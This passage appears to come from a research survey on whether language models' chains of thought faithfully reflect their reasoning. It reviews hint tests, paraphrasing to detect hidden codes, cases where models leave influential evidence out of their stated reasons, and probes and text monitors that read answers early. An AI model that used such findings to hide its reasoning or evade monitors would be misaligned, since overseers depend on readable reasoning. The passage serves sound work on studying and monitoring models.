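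A model may also leave the hint out of its chain of thought and still use that chain of thought to reach the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that fail the hint test and replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, it counts the chain of thought as faithful. This is a fair objection to treating an unmentioned hint as proof that the model didn't use the text. But it is a weaker standard of faithfulness, because an answer can depend on the text even if the text omits something else the answer depended on.

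Planted hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided them by asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggested that this came from a bias towards answering yes or towards answering no. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Sonnet 3.7 with thinking. The test detects only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model's reasoning was otherwise faithful.

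### Cutting and altering the text

Researchers can also change the chain of thought instead of the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several ways to do this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They stopped a chain of thought partway and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer as it did after the full chain, it hadn't needed the remaining steps. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue, since a model that relies on its steps should usually carry a mistake through to the answer.

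The same researchers tested whether the exact wording of a chain of thought might contain a hidden code. They paraphrased the beginning of the chain and let the model write the rest. If there had been a code, paraphrasing would have destroyed it and often changed the model's answer. But on most tasks, the more of the chain they paraphrased, the more often the model gave its original answer, presumably because it had less left to write. They concluded that any hidden code wasn't an important reason why reasoning improved accuracy.

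These edits could settle some questions about the button game. A researcher could change A's count in the long text from three reds in four presses to two in four and let the model continue. If the model then answered C, that would show that the written count affects its answer. In ProbCOPA, models listed alternative scenarios before rating everyday events, and the same method could show whether those scenarios affected the ratings.

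*Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a chain of thought changes answers, apart from any effect of its content, so a raw count of changed answers overstates how much the model depends on its reasoning. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler corrects for this. For example, if answers change in 30% of cases with filler and 20% with part of the real reasoning, only the 10-point difference reflects the content. After this correction, the base model in that study still depended on its reasoning, but only modestly.

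### Continuing from the same text

Altered text may be unlike anything the model would write itself. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by letting the model write several chains of thought about the same case and continuing each one several times. They credit the approach to Uzay Macar and colleagues, who treat a chain of thought as one of many the model could have written.

They used 30 cases from each of their three domains (kidney disease, the game Werewolf and social science experiments) and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, the model wrote five separate texts about how likely the outcome was, without having to give a number. It then continued from each text five times and stated a probability each time, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain. Smolin and Wilder calculated how much of the variation within a case went with the text:

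$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between texts}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within a text}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) would be 0 if the text the model continued from made no difference to its answer, and 1 if every continuation of the same text gave the same probability. The typical value was around 0.5. This would happen if, for example, the average answer varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers following any one text also had a standard deviation of 0.1.

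The belief a model reports depends partly on what it wrote first. Differences between the cases can't explain this, because all five texts came from the same model and prompt. This doesn't mean that reasoning produces half of the belief, because the ICC leaves out variation between cases. A model that always gives about 5% for one patient and about 60% for another could still have an ICC of 0.5. The final prompt also asked for reasoning before the number, so some of the variation within a text may come from this second round of writing.

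In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had the models write 20 texts per case and answer all 16 belief and decision prompts after each text. A model's answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same text than when they followed different texts. Answers that followed different texts still predicted each other somewhat, as one would expect if a model has much the same knowledge in every run.

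The texts may not describe what caused the beliefs. For example, a text might discuss a patient's blood pressure at length even though the patient's age led the model to write "fairly likely". A model continuing from that text would reproduce the high estimate, but this would not reveal the role of age.

### Whether necessary text is more informative

A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything, so the chain of thought it writes after a hint may be a justification for an answer it has already chosen. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this explains the failures in earlier tests. They also argued that if a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to reason in the text, where a reader can see it.

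*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* supports part of this argument. It inserts errors into chains of thought to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that the causal role of the text depends on how hard the task is. But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that necessary text needn't reveal what a reader wants to know. The argument splits the information that the text carries about the output:

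$$I(\text{text};\text{output})=I(\text{text};\text{feature})+I(\text{text};\text{output}\mid\text{feature})$$

Here "text" is the chain of thought and "feature" is the property of the output the reader cares about. Each $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows the prompt and, in the last term, the feature. If the task requires the chain of thought, the left side must be above zero, but the first term on the right can still be zero. Suppose a model writes a program and the reader wants to know whether it cheats on its tests. The chain of thought might determine which algorithm the program uses without revealing anything about cheating.

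Bürger and colleagues show a similar failure in practice. They gave models difficult classification problems, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. For their strictest test, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model answered correctly over 1,000 or more chains of thought, using the formula for $R$ above.

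Another language model read the chains of thought and judged whether each fact was absent, mentioned but not used, or used. Separating mention from use matters because models often copy out all the patient's details before they start reasoning. In a sample of 498 judgments, the researchers agreed with the judge at least 93% of the time.

When Qwen3-8B's diagnosis depended measurably on the patient's sex, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers. An entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason. On a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses, sex and age were also mostly unreported. The target in these experiments was the correct diagnosis, so the unreported evidence made the model more accurate.

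Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the written reasoning for harder steps, such as interpreting laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account only when it gave its answer. They had the model reason without knowing the patient's sex, then added it at the point where the answer had settled. This reproduced only about 7% of its usual effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Both facts therefore seem to influence the answer mostly by changing what the model writes, even though the model doesn't present them as reasons.

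This is strong evidence against the idea that necessary text is always informative, at least for models of up to 31 billion parameters, the largest the researchers had the resources to test. It doesn't identify which answers depended on the patient's sex, because $R$ is an average over many runs. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a good explanation should include any fact that changes the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. Someone who expects an explanation to give only the main argument might choose a higher threshold.

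Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning is informative about a process when that process requires many consecutive steps. If they are right, a chain of thought should show a long calculation, such as multiplying the likelihoods from 15 presses. It could still leave out a slight preference for early evidence or for the letter A, because such a preference needs no steps of its own.

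### Reporting how much the evidence counted

Judgment under uncertainty depends on how much weight each consideration gets, as well as on identifying the right ones. In the cab problem, two people can mention both the base rate and the witness and still reach very different probabilities.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether chains of thought reflect such differences in weight. Eight models answered factual questions with a document in the prompt that contradicted what they might have learned in training. Earlier work by the same researcher found that models are less likely to follow such a document when the subject is famous, much as a Bayesian with a stronger prior needs stronger evidence to change their mind.

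In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different instructions, only one of which told it to rely on its own knowledge. The two chains of thought were nearly as similar on average (0.784, where 1 is the maximum) as pairs that led to the same answer (0.817), and far more similar than pairs for unrelated questions (0.140). For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but then accepted a document's claim that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other.

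The similarity is weaker evidence against the written reasoning than it seems. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which would indicate which source the model had followed. The measure may also give high similarity to texts that discuss the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Still, the example shows that a reader can't always predict the answer from the facts in the written reasoning.

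The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On questions about obscure subjects, this rating was slightly higher when the model had known the answer before seeing the document. The correlation was only 0.134, so the ratings explain about 2% of the variation in whether the model already knew the answer, too little to rely on in any individual case. Jeripity Venkata nonetheless concludes that readers should look at expressions of confidence rather than the argument.

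Chains of thought may be least faithful when the model is unsure. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. When that belief was strong, models tended to give the same answer with or without a chain of thought, which isn't in itself a sign of unfaithfulness.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. The correlation was strongest, between 0.48 and 0.88, for the part of the measure that captures how much an answer depends on steps that shouldn't support it. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a trivial change can switch its answer, so irrelevant steps will appear to matter more. Tests of faithfulness under uncertainty therefore need to distinguish steps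 that really influence the model's belief from steps that have a small effect but change the answer because the probabilities were close.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause. Position influenced the shoppers much as the patient's sex influenced Qwen3-8B's diagnoses.

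In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people's reports of their thinking are more trustworthy when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they explain themselves afterwards, because they can report what they are attending to instead of reconstructing it. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the answer. But the model also computes with the text, because every later token depends on what it has already written. Bürger and colleagues' results show that the text can still omit an important influence, even if this dependence makes it a better record than human speech.

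It isn't clear whether models report their reasons better or worse than people do, because Bürger and colleagues had no human group. A fair comparison would give people the same patients, remove the same facts, and have them think aloud.

### A test for decisions under uncertainty

The button game would be a good test of faithfulness because researchers can calculate the posterior exactly and control how they change the record. They would first identify the rule that the chain of thought describes, then give the model records on which that rule and its rivals lead to different choices. For example, suppose the model writes that it chooses the button with the highest share of reds, and the record shows one red in one press of the first button and six reds in seven presses of the second. A model that follows its stated rule should choose the first button. If it chooses the second, something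 other than that rule determined its answer.

In the short text, we can instead move C's two greens to the first two rounds and its displaced reds to later ones, which leaves every count, and so the posterior, unchanged. A model that relies on C's opening reds should then answer C less often, while one that uses the totals should answer C as often as before. Suppose the model answers C in 60% of runs with the original order and 45% with the new one. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, the order influenced at least a quarter of the original C answers. If the order never appeared as a reason in the chains of thought, they would have omitted a bias that the fitted $\beta$ is supposed to measure.

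Researchers would have to repeat each version many times and ask for probabilities as well as answers, to distinguish a large change in belief from a small one that changed the answer only because the choice was close. If they also edited the chains of thought, they would need neutral filler text for comparison.

Each existing study has part of this design. Bürger and colleagues change the evidence and check whether the text reports its influence, but they score diagnoses as right or wrong and don't compare the models' beliefs with a calculated posterior. Smolin and Wilder measure how beliefs vary with the text, but not whether the text gives the reasons for them. Guiomar and colleagues have the exact posterior and fitted values for memory, but they interpret the two printed texts without altering them. They have released their code, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model, so other researchers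 could run the missing experiment.

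## Evidence from activations inside the model

Editing a chain of thought can show whether the words affect the answer, but not what the model computes as it reads and writes them. With open models such as gpt-oss-20b, researchers can record activations, the numbers a model computes while processing each token. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, and each one produces 2,880 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for patterns across all of them.

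### What a probe can and can't establish

The usual tool is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. To predict whether the model will choose button A, for example, researchers calculate

$$\hat y_A=b_A+\sum_{i=1}^{2880}w_{A,i}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ are the activations. Researchers fit the weights $w_{A,i}$ and the constant $b_A$ so that the result is close to 1 when the model chooses A and close to 0 when it doesn't. They then test the probe on examples they didn't use for fitting.

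A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, the activations probably encode the current round number, which has no bearing on which button is biased. A probe can also detect something related to its target instead of the target itself. The button with the most reds is often the one most likely to be biased, so a probe trained to find the most likely button might detect only the count of reds.

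A probe can fail even when the information is present in the activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer partway through its chain of thought. Linear probes performed near chance, but attention probes, which combine activations from many tokens and learn how much weight to give each, succeeded.

### One game at two levels of effort

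Guiomar and colleagues recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations in 50 button games at each effort level, covering 15 presses and the final answer. For each round they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the chain of thought, then trained linear probes to predict the model's choice.

The probes reached an $R^2$ above 0.8 at both effort levels. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. But when the researchers trained a probe at one effort level and tested it at the other, $R^2$ fell to about zero or below. They conclude that the model represents its choices differently at the two levels.

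Differences in writing style could also explain the probe's failure. A linear probe can fail if all the activations shift by a similar amount, even if the difference between choosing A and choosing C stays the same, and a change in style could cause such a shift. In the printed game, the low-effort text ends with a short instruction to return C, while the high-effort text ends with a full sentence giving A as the answer.

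In both texts, the chosen letter is also among the last few tokens. The probes worked best in early to middle layers, where activations still largely reflect the token the model is processing, so the probes may just have detected the letter. *Why2Speak* similarly warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text. The high $R^2$ therefore can't show that the model settled on its choice before writing.

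Guiomar and colleagues then followed the activations through one example game. For each button, they averaged the layer-1 activations from rounds in which the model chose it, then checked which of the four averages was closest to the activations in each round of that game. The posterior favored C until around round 11, then A. At high effort, the activations started closest to C's average, moved away in round 12, passed close to B's, and stayed closest to A's from round 14. At low effort, they stayed closest to C's throughout.

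This matches the fitted memory state, which follows the evidence at high effort and stays on C at low effort. But the posterior doesn't explain the detour through B. The example may be the printed game, whose posterior also switches in round 11. If so, B was the only available button in round 13, and the activations may partly have followed the letter the model had to name. That can't be the whole explanation, because D was the only available button in round 4 and the activations stayed closest to C's average.

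A single game is also weak evidence for a general pattern. Guiomar and colleagues could repeat the comparison across all 50 games and check whether the fitted memory predicts the activations better than the chosen letter does. They call the result correlational because they didn't change any activations to see whether the choice changed.

### When the final answer becomes readable

Researchers have to look at earlier activations to find out whether a model settles on its answer before stating it in the text. Boppana and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

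They used three methods to predict the model's final answer at successive points in its chain of thought. The first was an attention probe. The second was to cut the text short and make the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows how much faster, on average, each method's accuracy rose than the monitor's. A value near zero means the two improved at about the same rate.

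| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose values on the hard questions are still over half those on the easy ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could read larger models' answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier in the text. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe was near chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half.

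Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but keeps writing without revealing its answer. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on easy questions with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on hard questions. However, a model that favours an answer early may still be checking it, so the later text isn't necessarily a pretence. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed considerably, but not consistently at the same time as the changes.

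A probe might also detect the word the model is about to write rather than its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on synthetic puzzles in which the reasoning often names a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. Another probe, trained on the same activations to find the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

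The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Probe accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. This makes probes taken next to the chosen letter, as in the button game, especially hard to interpret. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate the model would mention. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that the answer could be decoded early on similar questions. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and type of probe together, so they can't tell which change caused the difference.

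*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that on harder benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer changed for the last time. This doesn't necessarily mean the models decided early. If an answer changes once at a random point, half of the text will come after the change on average, and if it changes twice, a third will come after the last change. Interpreting the percentages therefore also requires knowing how often the answer changed, and the last change can only be identified from the whole text.

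In other tasks, the decision forms late in the chain of thought or before it begins. *Why2Speak* probed a model at four points in its chain of thought as it chose whether to act or abstain, and found that the decision emerged late. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether reasoning models would call a tool, such as an external program, in some cases before the first reasoning token. The prompt alone may make the need for a tool obvious, as when a user asks for today's weather.

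Computing a posterior from 15 button presses is more like a multi-step problem than a recall question. If the contrast between easy and hard questions carries over to the button game, the answer should become readable from the activations only as the model works through the record. Testing this would require activations from throughout the text, not just its last five tokens.

### Changes in uncertainty as the model writes

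Researchers can also measure how uncertain a model is while it writes, without training a probe to find its answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this with five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and logic puzzles (ProntoQA). At each token they calculated three quantities:

- the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token
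- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token it chose, which is largest when $p$ is one half
- how strongly $p$ would respond to small changes in the model's parameters

They calculated similar quantities for the answer the model would eventually give. They then summarised how each quantity changed over the text, using its average in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these summaries to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

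On the mathematics problems, the best AUROC was 0.807, meaning the classifier ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 81% of the time. Using only the first 300 tokens, the classifier still reached 0.801. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct responses than in incorrect ones. On the logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from 0.799 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.519, almost chance, for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

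Early prediction doesn't mean that the model had already chosen an answer, because the classifier may partly detect how hard a question is. A model will probably be less uncertain from the beginning on problems that are easy for it. Uncertainty about the next token also differs from uncertainty about the answer, since a model can assign similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore" while having little uncertainty about its conclusion. The problems also have definite answers, so the study doesn't test whether a model's uncertainty matches a correct posterior.

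### Exact inference without written steps

In 2022 Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model does something like following Bayes' rule, without writing out a calculation, when it learns from examples in a prompt. In their account, the model infers the hidden process behind the examples and predicts what that process will produce next, without being told to apply Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) credits them with the first theoretical account of such learning as implicit Bayesian inference.

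Training to predict can directly reward Bayesian updating. Suppose a network is trained to predict flips of many coins, with every possible bias equally common, and its loss on each flip is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The network minimises its average loss by giving the probability that Bayes' rule prescribes given that coin's earlier flips. This does not establish whether a real network can learn to do so.

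In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks whose exact posteriors are known. They call these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels. The networks had about 2.7 million parameters and made their predictions without chain of thought.

One task used a hidden matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs and revealed the pairs one at a time. After ten pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the remaining ten, so the correct entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, far too many to memorise, yet the network's entropy differed from the correct value by only 0.003 bits on average. However, the task only requires tracking which outputs have appeared, not weighing stronger evidence against weaker.

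The other main task did require weighing evidence. It resembled an urn problem in which someone may swap the urn before every draw. There were five hidden states, and the prompt gave the chances of moving between them and of seeing each symbol in each state. The correct belief after symbol $o_t$ is

$$P(s_t\mid o_{1:t})\propto E(o_t\mid s_t)\sum_{s'}T(s_t\mid s')\,P(s'\mid o_{1:t-1})$$

The sum updates the previous belief to account for the possible swaps, using the transition probabilities $T$. The factor $E$ then weights each state by how likely it is to produce the new symbol. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Another transformer of nearly the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits, so the precision depends on the network's design and training.

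Transformers can therefore do nearly exact inference without written reasoning, at least in tasks like these after dedicated training. When general language models answer the button game badly in a single token, it is probably because their training didn't teach them this calculation in this form, rather than because transformers can't do it. The wind tunnels don't show that general models contain such a procedure. In the coin-flip experiments, models answering without a chain of thought often overweighted recent flips, which suggests that they don't apply such a procedure reliably.

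Dalal and colleagues found a sharper limit when networks also had to infer what kind of rule produced the data. In one task, the rule either shifted every number from 0 to 15 by the same amount around a 16-hour clock or matched the numbers at random. If both kinds of rule are equally likely at first, seeing two pairs that fit the same shift raises the probability of the shift rule to 0.94. A small transformer learned this task with an average error of 0.12 bits. The error rose to 1.28 bits when arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers and their meanings changed in every sequence, even though the prompt included a key. Networks up to 112 times larger also failed.

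A network trained only to look up symbols in the key was right every time, but one that had to combine the lookup with arithmetic was right just 18.6% of the time. A chain of thought might help by letting a model write down the result of the first step before starting the second, but the experiment didn't test this because these networks wrote no intermediate steps.

### What causal interventions would have to show

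To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models by shifting their activations along the direction associated with calling a tool. This reversed the model's decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. Steering provides better evidence than decoding alone, though the low end of the range suggests the direction sometimes has little effect on the decision.

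Agarwal and colleagues removed whole layers from their trained network, and each removal increased its error more than tenfold. So the network needed every layer, but this test can't identify which activations carry the belief, because removing a layer disrupts everything that layer does. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but it failed their validity checks, so they drew no causal conclusion from it.

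In the button game, researchers could make a more exact prediction. One more red on A multiplies the odds of A against C by 1.8. gpt-oss-20b's fitted sharpness at high effort is 1.60, so its odds of answering A rather than C should be multiplied by 1.8^1.60, or about 2.6. If researchers have found the model's belief in its activations, shifting that belief by the equivalent of one red should have about the same effect, while a shift of the same size in a random direction should not. The belief shift should also affect which button the model presses next, if presses and final answers depend on the same memory.

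Steering could still work by making the model more likely to write the letter A. To test this, researchers could ask the model which button is least likely to be biased. If steering strengthens the belief that button A is biased, the model should answer A less often, whereas if it only makes the letter more likely, the model should answer A more often.

To help establish what the written reasoning contributes, researchers could alter the belief before the model starts writing and then compare two conditions. In one, the model writes a new chain of thought. In the other, researchers supply its original chain of thought and ask only for the answer. If the answer changes only with new text, the belief affects the choice through what the model writes. If it also changes with the original text, the belief can affect the choice without changing the written reasoning.
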